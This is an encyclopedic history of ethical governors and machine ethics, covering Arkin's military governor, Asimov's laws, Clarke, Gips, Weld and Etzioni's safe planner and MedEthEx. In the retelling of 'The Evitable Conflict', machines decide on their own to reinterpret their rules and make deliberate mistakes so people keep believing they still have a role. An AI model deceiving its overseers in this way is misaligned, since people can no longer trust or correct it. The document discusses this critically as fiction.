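# Ethical governors for robots: a history of attempts to build moral rules into autonomous machines

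## What it means to build ethics into a machine

An ethical governor is a software component that compares each action a robot is about to take with a set of moral or legal rules, and permits, changes or blocks it. It belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines themselves follow moral rules or use moral reasoning. Before engineers attempted this, Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s gave fictional robots three built-in laws of robotics, which included a ban on harming people. Later authors most often start from the governor that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed for armed robots.

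In one of his group's test cases, an uncrewed aircraft patrols an area where its orders allow it to attack enemy soldiers, and it finds a group of them at a funeral. The control software identifies the group as the enemy and issues a command to fire. Before the command reaches the weapons, the governor finds a stored rule that protects cultural landmarks (the designers counted cemeteries among them) and suppresses the command. It also shows the human commander which rule stopped the attack. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, modelled the scene loosely on a real event, but they tested it only in a simulator. They also concede that the design depends on software that can accurately identify what it is looking at in the confusion of battle, which was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

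In the simulator, the governor appears to reduce harm, since the same aircraft without it would have fired. Arkin's larger hypothesis is that autonomous systems could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. But the governor's effect on harm is much harder to judge if it is also the reason an army fields the aircraft, or a government begins a war it would otherwise have avoided, because the right comparison is then with a world without the aircraft.

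In an early online survey by Arkin's own group, 69% of participants thought that robots would make wars easier to start. Arkin (2009) summarised the results in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the sample was unlikely to be biased towards alarm. However, the survey measured opinion, not whether robots actually make wars easier to start. Participants also named saving soldiers' lives as the clearest benefit of military robots. The two answers may be related, since a government can more easily start a war if fewer of its own soldiers will die.

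### Safe machines, moral machines and rules for people

The term "ethical robot" can refer to three quite different projects. An engineer can make a robot safe by design, as with a robot mower whose blade stops when someone lifts it off the grass. The mower does this with a switch and contains no moral rules. An engineer can also store moral rules in the robot as data and write software that applies them to whatever situation the robot meets. The third project is regulation, in which governments and professional bodies write rules for the people who build, sell and use robots. A treaty that bans a weapon, for example, takes effect through ministries and courts, not through software in the weapon. The term "robot ethics" is also ambiguous, because some authors use it for the conduct of people and others for the conduct of machines.

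*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, belongs to the second camp. His classification from the 2000s is still the usual way to sort the machines. His weakest category is the ethical-impact agent, any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and so are the robot jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as camel riders.

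An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations into how it works, usually for safety or security. Moor's example is the cash machine, which has to pay out the right amount and often caps daily withdrawals, but has no representation of honesty or theft. If a virus makes a computer send spam, Moor counts that computer as an implicit unethical agent.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, citing Asimov's robots, but he also imagined a practical system that would distribute aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and have to decide whom to help first. A full ethical agent makes the same sort of judgement and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have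 thoughts about things). The standard example is an ordinary adult human.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. He argued that a lack of awareness need not prevent a machine from doing ethics, since a chess program also lacks awareness and plays well because it receives the right information and processes it well. The comparison is limited because chess has an agreed test of who won. Moor recognized this and proposed that people judge a robot mainly by the justifications it could give for its decisions. He took more seriously the objection that computers lack common-sense knowledge, on which ethics depends heavily, and do best in well-defined domains.

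The governor in the cemetery is hard to place in this scheme. Unlike a cash machine, it holds its rules in readable form, each with a note of the law it comes from, and it can report which one it applied. But in the cemetery it finds a match and stops, without weighing anything. That makes it at most a thin sort of explicit agent, and a sceptic could fairly call it an elaborate safety catch. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in a chapter on what they call governor modules, mention the related question of whether following moral rules makes something a moral entity or only a "rule-conformist", but set it aside. They see no necessary problem with such a module in a non-sentient machine, but they do see one if the machine has its own agency and the module overrules its choices. None of this matters to the mourners, but it starts to matter when a situation comes up that no stored rule covers.

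### Where ethics can enter the control software

A robot's control software runs in a loop. Sensors deliver raw readings, such as camera images and distances. Perception software turns the readings into statements about the surroundings ("a vehicle, two hundred metres ahead"), planning software chooses an action, and the actuators (motors, grippers or weapons) carry it out. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a standard layered arrangement. The top layer generates a goal, such as delivering a package; the next turns it into tasks, such as picking up an object; the lowest turns those into movements, such as raising an arm.

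Recalculating a whole route takes too long to keep a robot from hitting a child who steps in front of it. Many designers therefore use a hybrid architecture, which combines fast reactions to sensor input with slower planning. The reactive part ties certain sensor readings directly to responses, such as turning away from a close obstacle, while the deliberative part uses a map and a mission to plan further ahead. Arkin's governor sits between a hybrid controller and the actuators.

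Designers can build ethics into this loop at three points, and Arkin's report to the Army recommends using all of them. They can put the rules into the planner and the reactive behaviours from the start, so that the software never proposes a forbidden action. A delivery robot's route planner, for example, might treat a school playground as a solid wall. If this works, later checks have nothing to catch. But the rules are spread through the code, where an inspector will struggle to find them, and anyone who alters the planner may alter the ethics by accident.

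A governor in the strict sense checks a machine's actions before they happen. In Nallur's description, the machine submits every plan to the governor and proceeds only if the governor approves. Because all actions pass through one place, engineers can add the governor to an existing robot, test it separately and see which rule it applied. However, the governor can use only the information the rest of the system supplies. If the perception software labels a hospital as a warehouse, the rule that protects hospitals is not applied. The designer also has to choose the rules in advance, and Nallur doubts that a machine with a fixed list can cope with situations its designer did not foresee.

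A governor that vetoes an action also needs a harmless fallback. In Arkin and his colleagues' formal account, the governor replaces an unethical lethal action with either an acceptable alternative or no response. This suits an aircraft that has not yet fired, but it works much less well for a care robot, which does not prevent harm by blocking its own arm while a patient is falling. Asimov's first law already covered harm "through inaction". A governor for civilian use therefore needs some way to predict what will happen if the robot does nothing.

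The remaining way to build ethics into a robot is to have it learn after it has acted. Arkin's group built a component for this, the ethical adaptor, which uses a number to represent guilt. The number rises when people criticise the robot's conduct, or when an attack does significantly more damage than the software had estimated. Each time the number passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off more of the robot's weapons for the rest of the mission, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and colleagues state that the robot feels nothing. The method's limit is that the robot adjusts only after somebody has been harmed. Nallur describes the adaptor as a device that transforms unethical actions into ethical ones, which is closer to what the governor does. Arkin also recommended a mechanism that advises operators about their own responsibility before they deploy the robot, but it doesn't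 change how the robot behaves.

### The name "governor"

The term "governor" comes from the steam engine. James Watt fitted his engines with a pair of heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spun. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and a linkage narrowed the steam valve; when it slowed, they sank and the valve opened again. Arkin and his colleagues regarded the reactive part of a robot as an engine that produces behaviour, and they wanted a device that would keep that behaviour within ethical bounds.

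The comparison with Watt's governor makes the ethical governor look a little better than it is. Watt's governor responds to a single physical quantity, speed, which its spinning balls register directly. No instrument directly registers whether a building is a hospital or a man is a soldier, so an ethical governor depends on many steps of interpretation before it can act. Watt's device also makes small, continuous corrections, whereas an ethical governor usually just refuses an action.

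Much the same idea also goes by other names. In his report to the Army, Arkin called the whole effort an artificial "conscience". In an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, he spoke of an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care, where the robot mediates between patient and caregiver. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield put their check into a fourth, "ethical" layer on top of the standard three. It contains a consequence engine, a simulator that predicts the outcome of possible actions. *Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) mentions a proposal for "AI Guardians", fast-acting systems that would oversee autonomous weapons. The word "conscience" suggests an inner life that none of these designs needs, while "layer" refers only to a position in the software.

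### The laws that designers tried to encode

Unlike designers of care robots, designers of armed robots had a written code of conduct that states had already accepted. It has two parts. The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, bind all sides in an armed conflict. Rules of engagement are a military force's own orders on when and how it may use force in a given mission, such as the order in the funeral simulation to attack only inside marked zones. In Arkin's design, the laws of war only prohibit actions, while rules of engagement can also oblige the robot to attack.

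The laws of war apply to the use of any weapon, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes them, has worked out what they imply for autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. The definition doesn't require intelligence, so it includes landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

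The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) sets out the three principles that matter most for the later designs. Distinction allows a force to attack only combatants and military objectives, never wounded or surrendering soldiers or any civilians. It may hit an enemy tank, but not a truck full of fleeing civilians, even if enemy soldiers drive the same model. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a full block of flats to hit one army lorry beside it would break this rule. Precaution requires a force to do everything feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing the less harmful weapon and calling off an attack that has become unlawful, for example because a school bus has pulled up next to the target.

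Opinions differ on whether software can apply these principles. Arkin and his colleagues thought the codes clear enough for first-order predicate logic, the ordinary logic of objects and their properties. They left deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, for less clear domains such as health care. The ICRC, by contrast, holds that decisions about who is a lawful target cannot easily be reduced to formulae. It points out that a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes part, though both thefts would look the same on camera. The white flag is also ambiguous, since France and Belgium read it as surrender and the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk. Nallur writes that no known governor could make the inference that proportionality requires. Arkin's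 prototype does search for the weapon and release point that will destroy the target with the least damage around it, but the result may not be what the law means by proportionality.

The ICRC also raises an objection that better software would not remove. It argues that the law addresses human commanders, who, when they activate the weapon, must judge every strike that might follow. Machines may perform technical tasks, but people must decide whether those tasks suffice. This reading comes from an organisation that is campaigning for a new treaty, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ on basic matters such as when an "attack" begins.

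A coded rule that is stricter than the law avoids some of the difficulty. A civilian building can become a lawful target while soldiers fight from it, and judging when that has happened takes the sense of context that the ICRC says machines lack. The rule in the funeral simulation avoids this judgement by forbidding any attack near a cultural landmark, whatever the people there are doing. The army gives up some lawful targets, but the software needs little more than a position and a map. The method works only for things that stay in their mapped positions, and it doesn't help with people in an open field who may or may not be soldiers.

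## 1942–1999: Asimov's laws and the first engineering versions

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of the usual plot, in which a robot destroys its creator. He wanted robots that sensible engineers might have designed. With the editor John W. Campbell, he worked out three laws that the manufacturers in his stories build into every robot's brain, and he first stated them in full in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. In 1985 Asimov put a Zeroth Law above all three. It has the same form as the First but protects humanity as a whole, so a robot may harm one person if humanity's safety depends on it.

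The laws had some influence on real engineers. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. But early industrial robots could not recognise a person, let alone foresee harm to one, and for decades the laws were applied only in fiction.

### How the laws fail in the stories

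In "Runaround", two men send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a place where a gas threatens to destroy the robot. Because they give the order casually and Speedy has an unusually strong drive to protect itself, it retreats as the danger grows, then heads back toward the selenium as the danger fades. It ends up circling at the distance where the order and its self-protection balance. As Robohub retells the story, the men break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger and telling Speedy that they will die without the selenium, which triggers the First Law.

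This deadlock comes from the brain Asimov imagined, in which the laws act as forces of varying strength, as the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers points out in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016). The wording of the laws wouldn't cause it, since an order outranks self-protection however casually somebody gives it. An engineer could avoid the deadlock by ranking the laws strictly, but the robot would then walk into the gas and destroy itself over a minor errand, which its owners probably wouldn't want either.

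Other stories depend on how robots interpret the word "harm". A mind-reading robot in "Liar!" tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them, and does more damage when the truth comes out. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that run the world economy decide, without being ordered to, to interpret the First Law as protecting humanity in general, to accept small harms to individuals for the sake of a greater number, and to make deliberate mistakes so that people will go on believing they still have a role. The Zeroth Law later made this interpretation official, but it is even harder to apply because a robot can see an injured person but not an injury to humanity, an objection that a roboticist raises in the 1985 novel.

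The clause about inaction causes trouble whether or not a robot has it. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep "rescuing" people whose work exposes them to short, fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain robots without the clause. Such a robot could, without breaking the rest of the First Law, drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

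A robot can also do harm without knowing it. In *The Naked Sun*, quoted in HRI Podcast's *The Laws of Robotics* (2021), a detective works out that one robot could poison an arrow without knowing the substance was poison, and a second could hand the arrow to a boy without knowing what the first had done. Both would have obeyed the law as far as they could tell. Similarly, a governor that receives a wrong label from the perception software can allow harm while following its rules.

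"The Bicentennial Man" concerns the Second Law, which doesn't distinguish between people who give orders. Andrew, a household robot who has won his legal freedom, is on his way to the library when bullies order him to take off his clothes and then to dismantle himself. He has to obey, and he can't resist without risking hurting them. A human friend arrives in time to save him.

### What a working version would need

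Clarke, an information technology consultant in Canberra, treated the stories as thought experiments in design. In two articles for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, he asked what a real system would need for the laws to control it.

A robot that followed Asimov's laws would first need to understand language much as people do. In one story a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly", and the much stronger robot bends the bar and ruins the controls of an experiment. The robot also needs a definition of "human". Whoever writes it can exclude people, for example by skin colour or accent, and the First Law will then not protect them. Even with a good definition, the robot has to judge degrees of harm. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot knocks the breath out of a girl as it snatches her from the path of a tractor, a rescue that would be impossible for a robot that could not inflict a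 small harm to prevent a large one.

Clarke also found situations that the laws don't cover. For example, they don't specify whether a robot ordered to do nothing until it hears its name must still rescue people in the meantime. If it doesn't have to, a burglar could disable a robot guard by giving it that order. The laws also give a robot's owner no more authority than anyone else, so a passer-by could cancel the owner's instructions. Clarke called this egalitarian, and noted that organisations, by contrast, commission computer systems for their own benefit.

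To close such gaps, Clarke wrote out further laws that the stories seem to assume. A robot must do the job its makers programmed it for, obey robots placed above it, and not help to build a robot that lacks the laws. He put a "meta-law" above these, under which a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the laws. In practice this would require a high-level controller, which Clarke tentatively called a "conscience", to detect possible breaches and report them or immobilise the robot. This is close to the idea of an ethical governor, although Clarke doubted that the technology, or even the underlying logic, could support it. He also wanted a way to audit robots and update their values.

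Clarke concluded that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules. His evidence doesn't quite support so general a claim, because it comes from stories about robots that can go anywhere and take orders from anyone, and most of the difficulties depend on that freedom. Clarke also thought that machines could take over decisions with known procedures and well-defined data, subject to cost and risk. Applying a rule against firing near a mapped cemetery is much closer to that kind of decision than to anything Asimov's robots face. His argument about complexity is more persuasive. Each law he added to close a gap brought new terms to define and new conflicts to resolve, and the three short laws lost the simplicity that had made them attractive. He thought their content might serve better as guidance for robot designers, and later authors wrote their own laws for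 that purpose.

### Which ethical theory could a robot run on?

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, had already dismissed the Three Laws on different grounds. Gips (1991) called them "laws for slaves" in *Towards the Ethical Robot*. He wanted robots that behaved more like ethical people, so he considered whether a programmer could use each of the main theories of how people ought to behave.

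Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results. A robot that followed one would need a description of the current situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to score the outcome. Gips regarded the last as the ethical part, and wrote the score as

$$\sum_i w_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is how well person $i$ fares and $w_i$ is how much that person counts. Suppose a robot can bring its owner a coffee, which is worth 1 to the owner, or help a stranger who has fallen, which is worth 10 to the stranger. With equal weights, as in classical utilitarianism, it helps the stranger by 10 to 1. If the programmer gives the owner a weight of 20, the coffee wins by 20 to 10. An egoist gives everyone else a weight of zero, while an altruist gives zero to himself. Another scheme gives more weight to people who are badly off, which answers part of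 the complaint that utilitarianism sacrifices a few unlucky people to the total.

Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in the formula, though it looks easy to program. Nobody knows how to predict one person's happiness in units that can be added to another's. The programmer also has to decide who gets a weight, and Gips asked whether foetuses, people in terminal comas, whales and robots should.

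Duty-based (deontological) theories hold that some actions are wrong in themselves. Gips thought these offered more hope, and gave as an example ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Such rules can conflict, as when a robot discovers that keeping a promise will cause someone pain. One response, from the philosopher W. D. Ross, is to treat each rule as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. But a program then needs a way to tell which duty is stronger. Gert allows an exception to a rule if an impartial rational person could publicly advocate allowing it. Gips found this test reasonable but "tough to implement". That seems to understate the difficulty, because a program that could apply the test would already have most of the moral judgement that the rules were meant to supply.

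Virtue-based theories concern what sort of character a person should have. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts. Gips thought this resembled connectionism, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains networks on examples instead of writing out rules, but he did not develop the idea.

Gips built no system and described his paper as speculative. He observed that ethical theories that fill whole books are often not detailed enough to program. He hoped that trying to program them would expose their hidden assumptions and so teach people something about ethics. He wrote that a government could build thousands of robots that acted as moral saints, but he wondered whether people would like the consequences. He suggested that a robot might serve best as an adviser.

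### A planner that must not destroy files

Weld and Etzioni (1994), computer scientists at the University of Washington, then tried to turn a small part of the First Law into working logic. *The First Law of Robotics* is mainly about "softbots", programs that act on computer files much as a robot acts on objects. In the main example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and the softbot does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has copied to tape.

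The softbot relies on a planner, a program that uses a list of actions and their effects to search for a sequence that leads from a starting state to a goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to it. A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, and it overrides the user's goal. A `restore` constraint names a condition that the agent may disturb while it works but should restore before it finishes. The user's goal overrides this second kind, on the assumption that users care more about their orders than about tidiness.

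Constraints of the first kind are written `dont-disturb(C)`, where $C$ is a condition. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world when the agent receives its command, and $W_j$ the state after its $j$-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every object that $C$ covers, $C$ remains true in every $W_j$ whenever it was true in $W_0$. The constraint therefore forbids only new damage. If it says that a user's files must be private, and one of them is already public, the agent need not hide that file but must not expose any others. No two such constraints can contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

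For the disk, they wrote this constraint:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. Anything that starts out as a file must therefore either remain one or have a copy on tape. Suppose that the disk contains `paper.tex`, which has no copy, and the planner considers deleting it to free some space. Before it adds the deletion to its plan, it compares each effect of that action with each constraint and works out when the two would clash. After a deletion `paper.tex` is no longer a file, so the deletion breaks the constraint unless the document is on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

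- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can ignore the threat. This fails here, because `paper.tex` still exists.
- **Confront.** Some actions have a harmful effect only under a certain condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false. This fails too, because deletion always removes the file.
- **Evade.** The planner can make the other half of the constraint true. Here it adds a step that copies `paper.tex` to tape, and the deletion becomes safe.
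- **Refuse.** The planner drops the deletion and looks for another way to free space.

The softbot therefore either backs the document up before deleting it or leaves it alone. If it can free enough space only by destroying documents, it should refuse the user's request. Each comparison takes little computation, since the time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The time for the whole search is less predictable, because ruling out unsafe actions may speed it up or may make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, possibly without end.

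The `restore` constraint works in two phases. If a user wants a message from some old, compressed mail files, the planner first works out how to uncompress and search them, without regard to tidiness. It then reviews the changes it would make and adds a goal to compress each file again. If it cannot achieve one of these clean-up goals, it drops that goal and tries the next. The first phase may choose a method that leaves a permanent mess even when a cleaner one is available. Weld and Etzioni said this had not happened in the cases they investigated, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

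They could have given the agent a numerical score for every possible state of the world, much like Gips's sum. They decided against it because an agent that looks for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs can stop at the first acceptable one. Without scores, the agent cannot weigh one harm against another. It also has no representation of why losing `paper.tex` would be bad. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm and write it down, and the wording matters a great deal. As written, the constraint would let the softbot free space by erasing the contents of `paper.tex`, because the empty file would still exist.

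The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has a predictable effect. These assumptions are reasonable for a disk with one user, but not for a street. Even the claim that a robot avoids people can have little basis. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was only avoiding heat sources.

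The largest omission is harm through inaction, since an agent that does nothing always counts as safe. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would try to stop a user from deleting his own files. But the agent wouldn't know what the user was trying to do and might tidy up while he was still working, which they expected users to find extremely annoying. An agent might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

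Weld and Etzioni called the paper "a call to arms" because they thought society would reject autonomous agents without safe planning. Wanting safety partly to win acceptance is hardly troubling for a program that tidies disks, but it is much more contentious when the machine is armed.

### Anderson's objection, and Asimov's defence

All these authors worried about what a robot might do to people. In a 2005 symposium paper, *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Anderson also worried about how people might treat robots. She argued that the Three Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not a robot has moral standing, which would mean that its interests count when people decide what is right.

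If Andrew qualifies for moral standing or rights, the laws make him a slave and are themselves immoral. He seems able to suffer, is aware of himself, and understands and wants freedom, and philosophers have proposed each of these as grounds for such status. Anderson accepted that any of this would be very hard to establish for a real robot, since a sceptic could always reply that somebody had programmed it to talk that way.

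Anderson drew on Immanuel Kant to argue that even a robot without moral standing should not be mistreated. Kant thought that animals had no moral standing but that people should still treat them kindly, because a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards other people. By the same reasoning, laws that leave a humanlike robot defenceless against bullies are bad for human beings. Anderson pointed out that Andrew's tormentors go on to insult the man who rescues him.

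This part of the case is weaker. The insult is an event in a story, and whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other has to be tested by experiment. The laws also bind only robots, so a country could adopt them and still make it a crime to order someone else's robot to take itself apart. Anderson acknowledged that the Kantian argument gets stronger the more a robot resembles a human being, so it is weak when applied to a softbot or an uncrewed aircraft. She objects mainly to unconditional obedience and the ban on self-defence, and a designer could change both and still forbid the robot to attack people.

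Like Gips, she thought it was better to start with a machine that advises people, partly because nobody would have to settle its moral status first. By then she and her colleagues were building one for health-care workers.

Anderson read "The Bicentennial Man" as Asimov's own rejection of the Three Laws. HRI Podcast similarly defends him on the grounds that he worked out the laws' limitations himself and used them to drive his plots. In a passage Clarke quotes, Asimov recalls his relief that the laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying new stories. This is a good defence of Asimov, but not of his laws. The stories are a useful collection of ways such rules can fail, but engineers can't learn from them how often a robot would fail in practice, because Asimov picked the cases that went wrong.

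## 2000–2006: machine ethics becomes a research programme

Colin Allen, a philosopher who worked mainly on animal minds, came to machine ethics through a leading AI researcher's list of topics on which philosophers could help the field, which included how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article, so he took up the question with Gary Varner, an ethicist and colleague. Allen (2010) recalls in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that they began by asking whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires, much the same question Gips had asked in 1991.

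Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" in 2000. An artificial moral agent is a machine that people describe as making moral decisions, and philosophers disagree about whether it would need understanding, consciousness or responsibility to count as one. The paper suggested a moral Turing test as a way round this disagreement. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, they discuss only right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than chance.

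People who hold different ethical theories could use this test to judge the same machine. But a machine could pass by discussing honesty well and still cheat, so Allen and his co-authors considered showing the judge descriptions of what the person and the machine had each done. A machine could fail that version by behaving conspicuously better than people do. They then suggested asking which of the two had behaved less morally, and passing the machine if judges didn't choose it more often than the person. Ordinary human conduct is a low standard, though, and a machine that did well in most comparisons could pass despite an occasional atrocity. Allen returned to the test in *Moral Machines* (2009), written with the technology ethicist Wendell Wallach, as Anthony Beavers notes in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*. Philosophers still argue about the test. Bohn defends it in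 *The Moral Turing Test*, and in 2025 he published a further reply to Diane Proudfoot's paper on it.

In 2004 the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Anderson argued at a workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that research on technology and ethics had dealt largely with how people use machines, and that at least some machines now needed an ethical dimension of their own. The association held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005, where Susan Anderson presented her critique of Asimov's laws. The field still had very little software. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, counted only three presentations that involved working systems, and called them "pretty primitive". He also describes two programs by Bruce McLaren that help people research a case but leave the decision to them. Truth-Teller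 compares two situations and lists their differences, and SIROCCO searches a database for earlier cases that resemble a new one.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Allen and Wallach sorted such projects by where the machine's ethics comes from. In a top-down design, the programmer starts with an ethical theory or code and turns it into rules for the machine to apply. Gips's weighted sum and Weld and Etzioni's constraints are both top-down. Anyone can read the rules, and the machine can cite them to explain its actions. The main weakness, according to Allen, is that it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in every circumstance. Some rules also lead to what he and Wallach called a "computational black hole", because no machine could gather and process all the information needed to apply them. For example, a robot that must choose the action with the best total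 consequences has no natural point at which to stop calculating.

In a bottom-up design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples, feedback or simulated evolution, without anyone writing down the principles first. The Andersons mention two early proposals in their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University suggested that a program could search the web for what people have considered acceptable and answer new questions statistically. A year later, Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor suggested training neural networks on existing cases. Such systems can respond to situations that nobody listed in advance. But once the systems become complex, people often cannot tell why they produced a particular result, so moral errors are hard to find and correct. Guarini tried his idea on cases of killing and letting die,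 and concluded that a machine would also need explicit principles to revise what it had learned.

Allen and Wallach favoured a hybrid of the two. (Here "hybrid" refers to the source of the ethics, not to the hybrid architecture that combines fast and slow control.) Training would give the robot sound immediate reactions, and the robot would later review the results against principles, then retrain its reactions or even amend the principles. In Allen's example, a robot on an errand should not simply take other people's things, but "never borrow a tool without asking" is too strict, since borrowing without asking is sometimes acceptable or even obligatory. He thought training was the best way to supply this sensitivity to context. But nobody knew how to build the hybrid, and a robot that could amend its principles could also make them worse. Allen admitted that a machine able to re-evaluate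 itself in this way might be where the project "slides" into science fiction.

When an interviewer asked whether this review was like Arkin's ethical governor, Allen said it was closer to the ethical adaptor, because the review happens after the robot has acted. He also pointed out that Arkin treats the laws of war as known and fixed, which he thought was possible only because Arkin restricts his robots to a well-defined battlefield and identifiable enemies.

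Allen's immediate aims were more modest. Machines already approved credit card payments and allocated hospital resources, and most of those that made harmful decisions could not take the harm into account. He and Wallach called a machine "operationally" moral if its designers had anticipated the situations it would meet and chosen the right action for each. A "functionally" moral machine could detect what mattered in a new situation and choose accordingly, without being a full moral agent. The practical question was whether a machine with some of this ability would be better than one with none.

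Some critics objected that calling machines "agents" helps people disown responsibility for their own technology. Allen took this seriously, but thought the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might instead make users wary of overestimating the machine. He offered no evidence that it has this effect. *The Future of Moral Machines* (Allen 2011) still described machines that can follow moral principles as a remote prospect.

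### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

The Andersons and Armen started with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the theory that looked easiest to compute. Their program JEREMY carries out Bentham's "moral arithmetic". The user lists the possible actions and the people each would affect, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person and how likely it is. JEREMY multiplies the two estimates, so a very pleasant result (2) that is very likely (0.8) adds 1.6 to an action's total. It recommends the action with the highest total. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that they gave up the theory because it could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

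They turned to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which Gips had also considered. Ross had left people to decide by intuition which duty was stronger, and the team worried that this would let people rationalise whatever they wanted to do. They therefore built MedEthEx, a program that uses experts' verdicts to learn when one duty outweighs another. It deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment recommended by a health-care worker, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

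First, an expert scores both options on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores run from −2, for seriously violating a duty, to +2, for satisfying it as fully as possible. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if it rests on something like a misunderstanding, outside pressure or the effects of a drug. The expert then states which option is right, and the program stores the verdict with the scores.

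In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him.

| | Preventing harm | Improving life | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The expert judges that the worker should accept the patient's decision, because a competent adult has the right to decide what happens to his own body. In the other three training cases, the patient's decision is not fully autonomous. One patient has heard false rumours about a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, and here too the worker should accept the decision. But the worker should try again to change the minds of a cancer patient who has persuaded himself that he is healthy and a depressed patient who refuses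 simple surgery that could transform his life.

The program also receives each case with the two options swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. It then uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Let $h$, $b$ and $a$ be the first option's score minus the second's for harm, benefit and autonomy. MedEthEx learned to prefer the first option if at least one of these conditions holds:

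- $a \geq 3$
- $h \geq -1$, $b \geq -3$ and $a \geq -1$
- $h \geq 1$ and $a \geq -2$
- $b \geq 3$ and $a \geq -2$

In the antibiotic case, accepting meets the first condition because $a$ is 3. Trying again meets none of the conditions because its $a$ is −3. If the same patient instead refuses the drug because of a false rumour, accepting scores only +1 for autonomy, and the differences for trying again become $h = 4$, $b = 4$ and $a = -2$. Trying again now meets the third and fourth conditions, so the advice changes to trying again. In ordinary language, the learned rule is that the worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or give up a large benefit.

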